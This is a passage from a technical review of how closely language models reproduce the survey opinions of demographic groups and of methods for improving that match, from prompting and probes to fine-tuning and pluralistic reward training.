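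### Recent audits of groups within countries

Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared models with Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952 on questions that did not mention religion and 0.902 on those that did. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.946 and 0.899, respectively. They concluded that models represent general social attitudes well and religious ones badly.

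The paper's other measures complicate this conclusion. By Jensen–Shannon divergence, GPT-4o-mini did no worse on the religious questions than on the others, and Gemini did slightly better. For a small version of Llama 3.2 in Taiwan, the paper lists a representativeness score of 0.95 next to a divergence of 0.88, where 1 would mean no overlap between the model's answers and people's. The two figures cannot both describe the same four-option questions. With so little overlap, most of the model's probability would have to move at least one option to match people's answers, which would hold the score to about 0.75 or less. The 0.95 probably comes from the non-religious questions and the 0.88 from the religious ones.

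The effect of language also depended on the measure. When Gemma 3 was asked about religion in Sinhala instead of English, its divergence from Sri Lankan opinion fell from 0.47 to 0.32, but the Hellinger distance, which also ignores order, fell only from 0.49 to 0.47.

An audit can also miss errors if it examines one characteristic at a time. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, gave six models, including GPT-5, the demographic profiles of 978 survey respondents and had them predict each person's answers to 20 questions about climate change. The predictions varied 28% less than the real answers. Models tended to predict too much worry for unconcerned groups and too little for worried ones.

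In the survey, White and Hispanic women were more concerned than men of the same ethnicity, while Black women were slightly less concerned than Black men. The models predicted more concern among women in all three groups. A check on gender alone would have shown that the models underestimate women's concern, but would have missed that they overestimated Black women's concern relative to Black men's. The number of observations implies only about 100 Black respondents, so the paper's findings about smaller subgroups, such as very conservative Black men, are based on very few people.

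*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) reports a related pattern on US policy questions. The model predicted the average views of moderates best and did worse towards either end of the political spectrum.

These errors matter more now that organisations use models in place of survey respondents. In 2026, Pew built "digital twins" of its panel members by giving a model each person's profile and earlier answers. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, tested how models use such profiles by giving each model eight of a person's earlier answers, then adding either that person's demographic details or those of a randomly chosen stranger. They ran the main comparisons on eleven open-weight models, and also tested GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-4.1 on the Pew data.

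When the prompt gave a respondent a stranger's profile, more group differences appeared if the researchers sorted the answers by that profile than if they sorted them by the respondent's actual group. The models were relying more on the profile than on the person. Researchers commonly check simulated surveys by seeing whether they reproduce known differences between groups. This result undermines that check, because a model can pass by attaching a typical answer to each group's label.

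Even with the correct profiles, the models made groups look too much alike. They preserved differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes to government and inequality. The errors were worst for religious affiliation and ethnic origin.

### Why reviewers find no consensus

In *Missing the Margins*, Sen, Lutz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 211 papers, released by the end of November 2024, on how well models represent demographic groups in uses ranging from simulated surveys to medical advice. Of the 211 papers, 29% concluded that models were representative, 34% that they were partly so and 32% that they were not. The rest drew no conclusion.

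Papers with favourable conclusions tended to report less. Of these, 30% gave no breakdown by group, compared with 10% of the unfavourable papers. Among papers that studied race, 47% of the favourable ones did not list their racial categories, compared with 9% of the unfavourable ones. Of the papers that never defined a target population, 45% reached a favourable conclusion, compared with only one of the nine papers about the world's population.

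These patterns do not show that a missing breakdown caused any particular conclusion. The reviewers also counted a paper as favourable if it introduced a successful method for reducing bias, which does not show that the models people already use are representative. But a favourable average with no breakdown by group is weak evidence that a model is representative, because errors for different groups can cancel out.

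### Forced choices, wording and order

People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree". In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined how much this format matters, using the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 statements and no neutral option. Ten of the 12 earlier studies they found instructed models to pick an answer.

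Without that instruction, three of the four GPT models the researchers tested never gave a valid answer, and the fourth gave only one. The researchers read 100 invalid replies from ten models and found that 63 argued both sides and only six were outright refusals. Forcing a choice therefore excludes the even-handed answer that many developers want, and then attributes an opinion to the model based on the remaining answers.

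The researchers next asked GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model to take a clear position in free text, such as a blog post. For 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral did the same for 23 statements. Neither model showed the reverse pattern on any statement. One possible reason is acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with any statement presented. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) uses open answers alongside multiple choice partly for this reason.

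Small changes in wording also changed the models' answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Rewording the question produced such contradictions on 23 statements and moved both models further across the political map than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

Free text doesn't remove the problem, since GPT-3.5 still contradicted itself on 13 statements when the writing task changed slightly. Researchers also have to label the stance of each answer. Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4 for this, which agreed with human labels at least 99% of the time, but their prompts had demanded a clear position, and hedged answers would be harder to label. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) similarly applies automatic stance detection to free-text answers to World Values Survey questions under varied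 prompts.

Newer models also gave inconsistent answers to multiple-choice questions. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number, often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

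Adding an answer option can also change the conclusion. Mazeika and colleagues studied how models choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria. Khan and colleagues found that the study's main results did not hold once a model could answer that it was indifferent. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) similarly adds "Don't know" to the answers for Pew questions.

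A bias towards one answer position can make a model look representative. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models questions from a US census survey and found that many favoured whichever answer was labelled A. When they shuffled the answers to correct for this, the averaged responses came close to an even split. A model that always picks A would produce the same result, since each of four answers would come first a quarter of the time.

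Such a model will seem to represent whichever group is most evenly divided. In the worked example, the even split scored 0.833 without expressing anyone's opinion. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with different prompts and answer orders, and report that their findings held. But the 43-model study shows why a ranking of groups needs a comparison with an even split before anyone treats it as evidence of whose views a model shares.

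### Describing opinions and sampling from them

A model may correctly state that 40% of a group holds a view and still not express that view 40% of the time. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, demonstrated this with a biased coin. They told a model how often the coin landed heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities it assigned to heads and tails were far from the stated ones. When they asked it to write out the percentages or a sequence of 30 flips, the results were much closer.

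They then tested all three methods on survey questions and on a new set of questions about which books people would like to read. They told each model which group to represent, and sometimes gave it examples of that group's answers. The table gives the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions), where lower is better.

| Model | Stated percentages | String of 30 answers | Next-letter probabilities |
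|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

An even split would have scored 0.363. GPT-4 did much worse than that when measured by OpinionQA's method, but much better when measured by the percentages it stated. Some of the error in the middle column is unavoidable, since 30 answers drawn from the true distribution would still be off by 0.115 on average.

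Meister and colleagues conclude that next-letter probabilities have made models look less aligned with groups than they are. Their conclusion holds for what a model knows about a group. But a user who asks a chatbot for its view on travel bans gets one answer and never sees the percentages. To test distributional pluralism, a researcher has to ask many times and count the answers. Liu and colleagues based their GPT-5 scores on stated percentages, so the scores do not measure how often GPT-5 would voice each opinion in conversation.

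### Correct totals, wrong combinations

Suppose half of a population favours higher taxes, half favours stricter immigration rules, and nobody favours both. A simulation that decides each answer by a separate coin toss would match both totals and get a perfect result on every score described so far, even though a quarter of its simulated people would favour both policies.

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, looked for this kind of error in 193 questions from the World Values Survey. They compared two ways of making the small model Phi-3 answer as one of ten groups, such as Germans, women or conservatives. One was to describe the group in the prompt. The other was to use OpinionGPT, a set of low-rank adapters that its developers had trained on Reddit posts by members of each group. (Developers can also fine-tune a model on survey answers themselves.)

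OpinionGPT matched the totals for individual questions better in eight of the ten groups. The researchers then took each pair of questions that had ordered answers and calculated whether groups with high average answers to one also had high average answers to the other. Finally, they checked how well the resulting pattern of correlations matched the human one:

| Method | Match across questions | Match across broad topics |
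|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Description in the prompt | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| Two random halves of the human data | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The method with the better totals did worse on the correlations, and both methods fell far short of the human benchmark. The study used one small model and only ten groups, several of which overlap, so the size of the gap may differ in larger models. It also compared group averages, which cannot show whether a simulated individual holds a believable combination of views. The results are therefore of limited use to a company that wants to simulate individual voters, but even to compare groups, the company would need a test like this one.

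Some errors can be detected without human data. If a model simulates men rating a claim's harmfulness at 2 out of 6 and women rating it at 4, its rating for the average person should fall between the two. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) ran this check on claims about four divisive topics. Only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt passed when the average had to fall in range for 80% of claims. None of the nine models in the wider study, which included GPT-5-mini, passed all of its tests. A model can pass the check on averages and still be wrong about both men and women, so passing would only justify paying for a proper survey.

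### What an evaluator should report

The right test depends on the aim. Opinion distributions suit distributional pluralism, and steerable pluralism when the prompt names a group. They cannot show whether a single long answer covers every reasonable view, which needs a separate kind of benchmark. Whatever the aim, readers need the following details to interpret a score:

- the population, the date of the survey, the weights, and the definition and size of each group;
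- the exact model version, along with any background instructions and sampling settings;
- the questions, the language and the source of any translation;
- every wording and answer order the evaluator tried, and how much the results changed between them;
- whether the model had to choose an answer, how often it refused or argued both sides, and how the evaluator classified free text;
- whether the distribution came from next-letter probabilities, stated percentages or repeated answers;
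- the distance measure, with scores for an even split and for a second sample of real people;
- results for each group, and for combinations of groups where the sample is large enough, with margins of error.

Röttger and colleagues also recommend keeping claims as narrow as the test behind them. The claim "DeepSeek-R1 does not represent Egyptians" goes well beyond what Liu and colleagues measured. They asked DeepSeek-R1 in English to state percentages for 144 survey questions, and its answers scored 0.786 against those of Egyptian respondents and 0.897 against those of Americans.

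## Training a model to match the opinions of many groups

A developer who finds that a model's answers differ greatly from those of Egyptians, or of Americans over 65, can try to reduce the difference. Some methods change only the prompt. Others correct the model's answers afterwards, read predictions from its internal computations, or retrain it on survey data. From first to last, these methods require more data, more computing and more access to the model.

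### Naming the group in the prompt

Santurkar and colleagues told models whose answers to give in three formats, and later studies have kept the names. For someone who lives in the American South, they work as follows:

- QA puts a multiple-choice question about where the person lives, with the answer filled in, before the survey question.
- BIO opens with a first-person sentence such as "I currently reside in the South."
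- PORTRAY instructs the model to answer as if it lived in the South.

None of this requires survey data or access to the model's weights, but the results are erratic. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, tried all three formats for 22 US groups on the OpinionQA questions. They measured the average Wasserstein distance between the predicted and real answers, where lower is better. Predicting an even split across the answer options scored 0.178. Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, did better than that only with QA (0.173), and scored 0.193 with BIO and 0.195 with PORTRAY. The much larger Llama-3-70B scored 0.138 with QA but 0.209 with PORTRAY, which is worse than the even split.

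Asking models for percentages makes the group label less risky but not much more useful. In *Beyond Sociodemographic Prompting*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) had models state the share of people who would choose each answer, with and without a group label. The average alignment score across five models was 80.1% without the label and 81.1% with it. The label helped in nine of the 15 combinations of model and survey.

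The main danger is stereotyping, as with the model that answered as a Russian. A model given only a group's label has little to draw on except what its training text associates with that group. Kambhatla and colleagues suggest that asking for a distribution of answers may reduce caricature, because it can show disagreement within the group. They still warn that the approach essentializes people by treating one trait as the source of their opinions.

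Prompting is useful when there are no survey data and a rough answer is enough, for instance to check whether a draft question is likely to divide people. It is a poor basis for claims about what a group thinks.

### Correcting the answers with a few known results

Researchers often already know how a group answered some questions, and the simplest way to use those results is to put them in the prompt. In a study of global opinion presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Liu and colleagues gave each of eight models five real answer distributions from the target country. For China, this raised the average alignment score from 0.836, with the country's name alone, to 0.860. Writing the whole prompt in Chinese raised it further, to 0.877. For Germany, the five examples made almost no difference in English (0.858, against 0.861 for the name alone), but with examples in German the score rose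 to 0.890. Suh and colleagues had less success with five examples on older models. Llama-3-70B scored 0.166, worse than with QA and no examples, perhaps because they also required the answer in a rigid computer-readable format.

Kambhatla and colleagues left the prompt alone and corrected the output. They fitted a regression that takes the share a model gives to one answer and predicts the share that people gave it, then rescaled the results to add up to 1. In its simplest form the correction is a straight line,

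$$\text{corrected share} = a + b \times \text{model's share}.$$

In the earlier example, people's answers split 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a one-answer model gives 1, 0, 0 and 0. With $a = 0.15$ and $b = 0.4$, the corrected shares are 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, and the alignment score rises from 0.667 to 0.933. The same line turns the reversed model's 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 into 0.19, 0.23, 0.27 and 0.31. Its score also rises, to 0.767, but it still presents the least popular answer as the most popular, because this kind of correction fixes overconfidence but cannot fix a wrong ranking.

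Across 15 models and three surveys, the correction improved alignment by 16.3% on average, and it helped in 94.8% of settings. As few as five questions with known answers were enough to get close to the lowest error. Most of the gain came from settings in which the researchers built a distribution by repeatedly asking the model to pick one answer. In those settings, the five main models averaged about 64 before correction and 85 after. When the models stated percentages, the average rose only from 80.1 to 85.1, and Claude 3.5 did not improve on OpinionQA.

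Some of the gain may also be unrelated to the models' answers. On the World Values Survey, nine of the 15 corrected scores for prompts without a group label were exactly 80.3, across four models. The corrected scores for high, middle and low earners were likewise identical for Claude, Llama and Mistral. This would happen if the regression gave every option the same share regardless of the model's answers, so 80.3 is probably the score of an even split.

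Applying the same correction to every group also harms some of them. The average score across models rose from 69.7 to 81.1 for Central Africans, but Llama's score fell from 94.7 to 84.8 for Northern Europeans and from 94.7 to 83.5 for Australians and New Zealanders. The correction flattened answers that had been nearly right. Each group had only four to six test questions, so few of the individual differences were statistically significant, but the groups whose scores fell tended to be those the model already matched well.

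This method suits people who use a commercial model and cannot change its weights, but have at least a few real results from the same survey. They should check each group separately and compare the corrected answers with an even split.

With more known answers, a researcher can build a synthetic panel. Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, had a model answer a survey as many invented characters, each with its own values and habits of thought, and kept adding characters whose answers differed from those already there. A regression then picked a small set of characters and weighted their answers to reproduce the public's totals on most of the questions. On the remaining questions in 14 Pew surveys, the mean squared error was 0.014, or a typical error of roughly 12 percentage points per answer. Each survey cost about 80 cents. In one test the method was competitive with a model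 that other researchers had fine-tuned on surveys, while using less than 3% of the training data. But it reproduces only a population's totals, so it does not show which groups hold which views.

### Reading opinions from inside the model

As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A last step, the unembedding, turns the final list into a probability for every possible next word. A researcher can skip that step and train a probe, a small statistical model that predicts the survey result directly from the activations $x$. A linear probe for a question with several answers computes

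$$\hat p_k = \frac{e^{\theta_k \cdot x}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j \cdot x}},$$

where $\hat p_k$ is the predicted share for answer $k$. Training adjusts only the numbers $\theta_k$ and leaves the language model as it was.

Jahanparast, Hong and Chang trained such probes for 22 groups in *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* (ICLR 2026). The probes' predictions matched people's answers 52% to 66% better than the models' own outputs did. This was competitive with fine-tuning and took nearly one three-hundredth of the computation. Information about the groups' opinions appeared quickly in the middle layers, and the researchers concluded that prompting does badly because the unembedding, the model's last step, reads this information out poorly.

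They also found internal features that respond to particular groups, and changing those features moved the model's answers toward or away from a group's answers. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* had already found political ideology represented in a model's attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) also uses a model's internal states to better predict the preferences of the characters it is assigned.

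But a better match does not prove that a model has detailed knowledge of each group. A probe is trained on real survey results, so it may partly learn how poll answers are usually distributed. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, tested this with Mistral-7B and 169 narrow groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29. In one attention head, groups with similar opinions tended to have similar activations, and a probe on that head came 21% to 31% closer to the survey results than the model's answers did. Yet the probe recovered almost nothing about how the groups ranked on any single question, so its estimates could be closer to the truth for both Democrats and Republicans without showing which group was more in favour.

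Robbani also swapped one group's whole description for another's in the prompt. The model's predictions moved by less than 2% of their error, and not reliably toward the new group's real answers. Jahanparast and colleagues showed that group features can change a model's answers when a researcher manipulates them, but those features could still have little effect in ordinary use. Robbani's probe used only 128 numbers from a single head of a small 2023 model, so a probe with more input might rank the groups better. The test is still worth repeating on any probe before someone uses that probe to compare groups.

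Probing makes sense for a researcher who has the model's weights and good survey results but lacks the resources to fine-tune the model. The probe's prediction is separate from the model's output, so attaching a probe to a chatbot doesn't change the answers it gives users.

### Fine-tuning on survey results

Suh and colleagues trained models directly on polls to change the models' answers. Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,362 questions. The 3,229 training questions come from rounds of Pew's American Trends Panel that OpinionQA does not include. Each question comes with the answers of 22 groups defined by region, education, gender, race, income, politics or religion, which makes about 70,000 pairs of a group and an answer distribution. The other 133 questions come from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs, and are used only for testing. The researchers also checked the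 training data for reworded OpinionQA questions.

They trained low-rank adapters of rank 8. The prompt named a group and asked a question, and training pushed the model's probabilities for the answer letters toward the group's real shares. The quantity to minimize was the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_H \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_a p_H(a)\,\log\frac{p_H(a)}{p_\theta(a)},$$

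where $p_H$ is the human distribution and $p_\theta$ the model's. The order matters because the two directions punish different mistakes. Take the earlier 60/30/10 split on the travel ban, and a model that always answers "ban". In the forward direction the divergence is infinite, because the model gives no probability to answers that 40% of people chose. In the reverse direction it is only $\ln(1/0.6) \approx 0.51$, since the model never says anything that people don't say. Forward divergence therefore forces a model to cover minority answers. Minimizing it is also equivalent to ordinary training on every respondent's answer one by one, without the need to repeat each question thousands of times.

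The training target mattered more than the formula. When the researchers trained on the Wasserstein distance instead, the final distances were about the same. When they trained only on each group's most common answer, the model did much worse. Modular Pluralism, a baseline that combines several community-trained models, had a similar weakness. It named the most common answer more often than prompting did, but its distance of 0.285 was far worse than that of an even split across the answers.

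The next table compares the QA prompt with fine-tuning. To estimate how much improvement was possible, Suh and colleagues also measured the distance between the human answers and random resamples of the same respondents. No method can be expected to beat this sampling floor, which was 0.031 on OpinionQA and 0.033 on the General Social Survey. "Excess removed" is the share of the distance above the floor that fine-tuning eliminated.

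| Model | OpinionQA, before → after | Excess removed | General Social Survey, before → after | Excess removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 → 0.106 | 47% | 0.206 → 0.121 | 49% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 → 0.102 | 49% | 0.196 → 0.113 | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 → 0.096 | 47% | 0.187 → 0.115 | 47% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 → 0.094 | 41% | 0.160 → 0.096 | 50% |

Fine-tuning roughly halved the avoidable error, and it worked as well on the other institution's survey as on Pew's own. The lowest error on OpinionQA was still three times the floor. After training, the 70-billion-parameter model was only slightly better than one a tenth its size, which suggests that the survey data limited the result more than model size did.

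All 22 groups benefited by similar amounts. For Llama-2-7B, training removed between 38% and 54% of the excess for each group. Suh and colleagues attribute this to giving every group the same number of training examples, regardless of its size in the population. The drawback is that the shares the model learns for small groups are less precise, because they are estimated from few people. Muslims, for example, made up 0.7% of respondents in one of the Pew surveys.

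The gains also extended to groups that had not appeared in training. The training data contained no age groups and only a general category for conservatives, yet the distance fell from 0.195 to 0.115 for people aged 65 and over and from 0.208 to 0.107 for very conservative people. Older people were not entirely new to the model, however, because their answers were already in the training data under their region, gender or religion.

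A model could improve overall without learning to tell groups apart, so the researchers compared each group's real answers with the model's predictions for other groups. If the group label affects the predictions, the mismatch should grow as the groups become less alike. It did for the fine-tuned model across six levels of education, only two of which had appeared in training, but not for the original model.

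More training data would improve the model, but slowly. Training on a random quarter of the data gave 72% to 78% of the improvement from the full set. Suh and colleagues extend the trend to estimate that Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much data to reach 0.07. That is about 80,000 questions, which would take Pew more than six decades to ask at its rate of some 20 surveys a year.

Fine-tuning is worth the expense for an organization that needs predictions for many groups on many topics and has both the model weights and the survey archive. It is less clear that fine-tuning would improve a chatbot. Fine-tuning the chat version of Llama-2-7B gave significantly worse results on the General Social Survey than fine-tuning the base model, in line with the earlier finding that post-training makes models worse at predicting what people do. Suh and colleagues also based every score on the probabilities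 of answer letters, and did not test what opinions the models would express in conversation.

### When one answer has to serve everyone

SubPOP's prompts always name a group, so the model can give different answers for different groups. But a chatbot often has no information about who is asking, and then it has to use one set of answers for everybody. Liu and colleagues propose the average of all countries' opinions as a plausible target for this situation. An average target serves people worst when their opinions are furthest from it, and ordinary training on human feedback makes this worse by giving larger groups more influence.

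Suppose nine in ten annotators prefer an answer that defends a travel ban and one in ten prefers an answer that opposes it. The usual reward model assumes that people choose answer A over answer B with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

To reproduce the 90% preference for A, the reward model has to set $r_A - r_B = \ln 9$. In the formula given earlier, ideal training multiplies the base model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$. If the base model was equally likely to give either answer, the trained model favours A by $9^{1/\beta}$ to 1. With $\beta = 1$ that is 9 to 1, which matches the annotators. With $\beta = 0.5$ it is 81 to 1, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the model almost never gives the minority's answer.

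Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved a general version of this problem. If a group makes up a share $\eta$ of the annotators, the gap between the model it gets and the model that would suit it best is at least proportional to

$$\varepsilon\,(1-\eta),$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. For equally distinctive groups, the guaranteed loss is nine times as large at 10% of the annotators as at 90%. They also showed the effect in a small experiment with film reviews, in which a majority liked positive text and a minority liked brief text. The trained model wrote very positive reviews and ignored brevity.

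Their remedy borrows an egalitarian rule from the theory of social choice. It learns a separate reward model $r_u$ for each group $u$, then trains the language model $\pi$ to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r_u(y)\,],$$

with the usual penalty for straying from the starting model. If nobody has recorded which group each annotator belongs to, the method alternates between assigning annotators to the reward model that fits them best and refitting the reward models.

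The following invented values show what changes.

| Answer | Value to the 90% | Value to the 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defends the ban | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Opposes the ban | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Sets out both cases | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

A model trained to maximize the average score always defends the ban. A model trained on a max-min objective presents both cases, which lowers each majority member's score by 0.3 and raises each minority member's by 0.7. The majority loses more when no decent compromise exists. Without the answer that presents both cases, a max-min model does best by choosing between the other two at random. Each group then gets 0.5, so the average is 0.5, compared with 0.9 under the average objective.

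Max-min training also prioritizes the least satisfied group, regardless of its size or preferences. If some annotators are satisfied only by responses that show contempt for immigrants, the training treats them as a neglected minority unless the developer has excluded that preference.

Keeping reward models separate can help even when no group is outnumbered. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated three groups of 20 raters, who preferred concise, detailed and technical answers respectively. A single reward model predicted their choices 46.9% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss, while separate models predicted them 67.9% of the time. Because the groups were the same size, the result demonstrates that one reward model cannot fit preferences that contradict each other, although the paper presents it as neglect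 of minorities.

### Learning what a small group wants

A max-min objective can protect a group only if the reward model for that group is accurate, and a small group supplies few comparisons for training it. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. With max-min training, the minority came near parity with the majority only once its share reached about 20%.

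The alternative assumes that groups have something in common, so it learns one set of underlying traits from everyone's comparisons and only a short list of weights for each group. In the paper's analysis, the error of a separate reward model shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group, while the shared version's error shrinks with the square root of the number from all groups. For a 1% minority, that is a tenfold difference. The table gives the minority's average score under each method, where higher is better. Training on the groups' true preferences scored 0.808 for film reviews and 0.415 for mathematics.

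| Minority share | Film reviews: max-min | Film reviews: shared traits | Mathematics: max-min | Mathematics: shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing helps most when the minority is very small. In mathematics, the older method was better when the minority was 15% or more. The researchers built both tasks so that the groups had a preference in common (brevity in one, correct answers in the other), which favours their method. Groups that disagree about abortion may have less in common. These scores leave out the majority, so they don't show how the minority's gains affected it.

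The starting model is another source of majority bias. If fine-tuning has fitted it to majority behaviour, a training penalty for moving away from it preserves the bias. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore gives one model separate starting points for majority and minority users.

A service that knows something about its users can avoid much of the trade-off by giving different people different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) presents a method that does this for groups that overlap, so a user can count as both young and rural. The method learns a single policy from one comparison per user. Within any of the named groups, no fixed mix of answers would beat that policy by much.

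They measure success by distortion, which is the satisfaction a group would get from the best fixed mix of answers, divided by the satisfaction it actually gets. A value of 1 means that the group loses nothing. Comparisons can't usually bring distortion all the way down to 1, because they reveal which answer someone prefers but say little about how strongly. If $b$ measures how reliably people choose the answer they like better, the best guarantee that holds for every possible set of preferences is

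$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{b}+1}{e^{b}-1}.$$

This is 1.08 when $b = 1$ and 2.53 when $b = 5$. The guarantee gets weaker as people become more consistent, because someone who always picks the answer they prefer doesn't reveal how much they prefer it. Groups whose members mostly agree can do much better than this worst case.

In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under a method that gives everyone the same mix. Distortion fell in every group, including the majority. Small groups still need a lot of data, because the error depends on how many sampled users belong to the group. A group with 1% of users needs a total sample ten times as large as a group with 10%. The guarantee also covers only one prompt with a fixed list of possible answers, not open conversation.

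### Predicting a group and representing it

Giving people the opinion that is popular in their group does not benefit them as clearly as serving them the coffee they like. Someone who asks whether to support a travel ban may disagree with most people of the same age and religion, and either way they hear only one side.

A model can also predict a group's answers accurately without representing the group. The invented characters in *Prompts to Proxies* can reproduce a nation's totals, although no character stands for anyone in particular. In some comparisons on the World Values Survey, characters written for another country did better on average than local ones, though local ones helped on questions where cultures diverge. Robbani's probe got closer to each group's answers while capturing almost none of the differences between groups. Anyone who claims that a model represents a group should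 at least change the group's name in the prompt and check that the answers move toward the new group's real opinions, as Suh and colleagues did for education.

A model that passes would still only reproduce what some members of the group told a pollster on a certain date, in answer to questions the pollster chose. People who answer a survey can change their minds, reject the question or object to how someone uses their answer, but a model trained on their answers gives them no way to do so. A close fit also doesn't show whether they would accept the model as speaking for them. Suh and colleagues therefore recommend their models for piloting surveys and for deciding which groups to sample more heavily, not as a substitute for asking people.

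## Getting one answer to cover several viewpoints

Fine-tuning on survey results can correct how often a model voices each opinion, but a user normally reads a single answer. Overton pluralism requires that answer to include all the reasonable views. To do this, a developer has to identify those views and get the model to state them in a way their holders would accept.

### What ordinary post-training does to variety

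Sorensen and colleagues suggested that human feedback might already push models towards such answers, to the extent that users like them. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) looked for this effect in Llama-2-7B. They asked the base and chat versions 434 yes-or-no questions on controversial topics and sampled five answers to each question. GPT-4 then labelled every answer "yes", "no", "both" or "other".

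The base model's answers mostly took one side, which often changed from one sample to the next. Post-training led the chat version to give both sides in most answers, so answers to the same question varied less. Their overlap in vocabulary rose from 0.17 to 0.36, and their average length rose from 37 words to 412.

Lake and colleagues also checked whether post-training had removed useful content. On 50 open-ended questions, GPT-4 tended to give low helpfulness ratings to the base model's answers that contained material missing from the chat version. But GPT-4 had also been through post-training, so its ratings may favor the same kind of content that the chat version includes.

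The base model also gave answers very similar to the post-trained model's when the prompt included examples and hints, with no change to its weights. Post-training seems to have brought out a way of answering that the base model already had. If so, post-training cannot be relied on to supply a viewpoint that the original training text lacks.

### A panel of models

Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, tried adding an instruction to reflect diverse values and perspectives. The instruction did not reliably improve the replies, which often followed a rigid "on one hand, on the other" template.

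Their alternative gives the main model comments from several viewpoints to summarise. They fine-tuned six copies of the small model Mistral-7B with low-rank adapters, each on a different collection of left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning news or social media. When a user asks a question, each of these community models writes a comment. The main model receives the question and combines all six comments into one answer.

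The researchers measured coverage on situations that each came with a list of relevant values. They counted how many of those values each answer reflected, using an entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another. The panel covered 27.8% more than the best alternative when the main model was the chat version of Llama 2 13B, and 50.3% more when it was ChatGPT. Five human annotators also picked the panel's answers as more pluralistic more often than those of any alternative, though they agreed with one another only moderately.

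The method works with a commercial model whose weights are secret, and developers can add a missing community by training one more small model. But each answer requires seven models. The default panel also divides opinion along a left–right line. Someone who supports a travel ban that separates them from family may hold a view that none of the panel's six models would express.

### Training one model to list many views

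In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained a single small model to do what the panel does. Their method, OP-GRPO, has five steps.

1. **Collect reference views.** The researchers started from ValuePrism, a dataset of social situations with machine-written views that people had then reviewed. They removed near-duplicates and had a language model add views until every situation had at least five.
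2. **Train a similarity model.** This small model turns a sentence into a list of numbers and compares two sentences by the angle between their lists. Training moves sentences that express the same view closer together and pushes others apart.
3. **Teach a format.** A larger model, Qwen3-14B, wrote 16,000 example answers from the reference views. Each has a list with one line per view, beginning "In the perspective of", followed by a summary in ordinary prose. The small model learns to imitate them.
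4. **Match the lists.** The small model writes several answers to each question, and an algorithm pairs the views in each list with the reference views.
5. **Reward the answers.** Each answer receives a score, and training makes the answers that beat the average for their question more likely.

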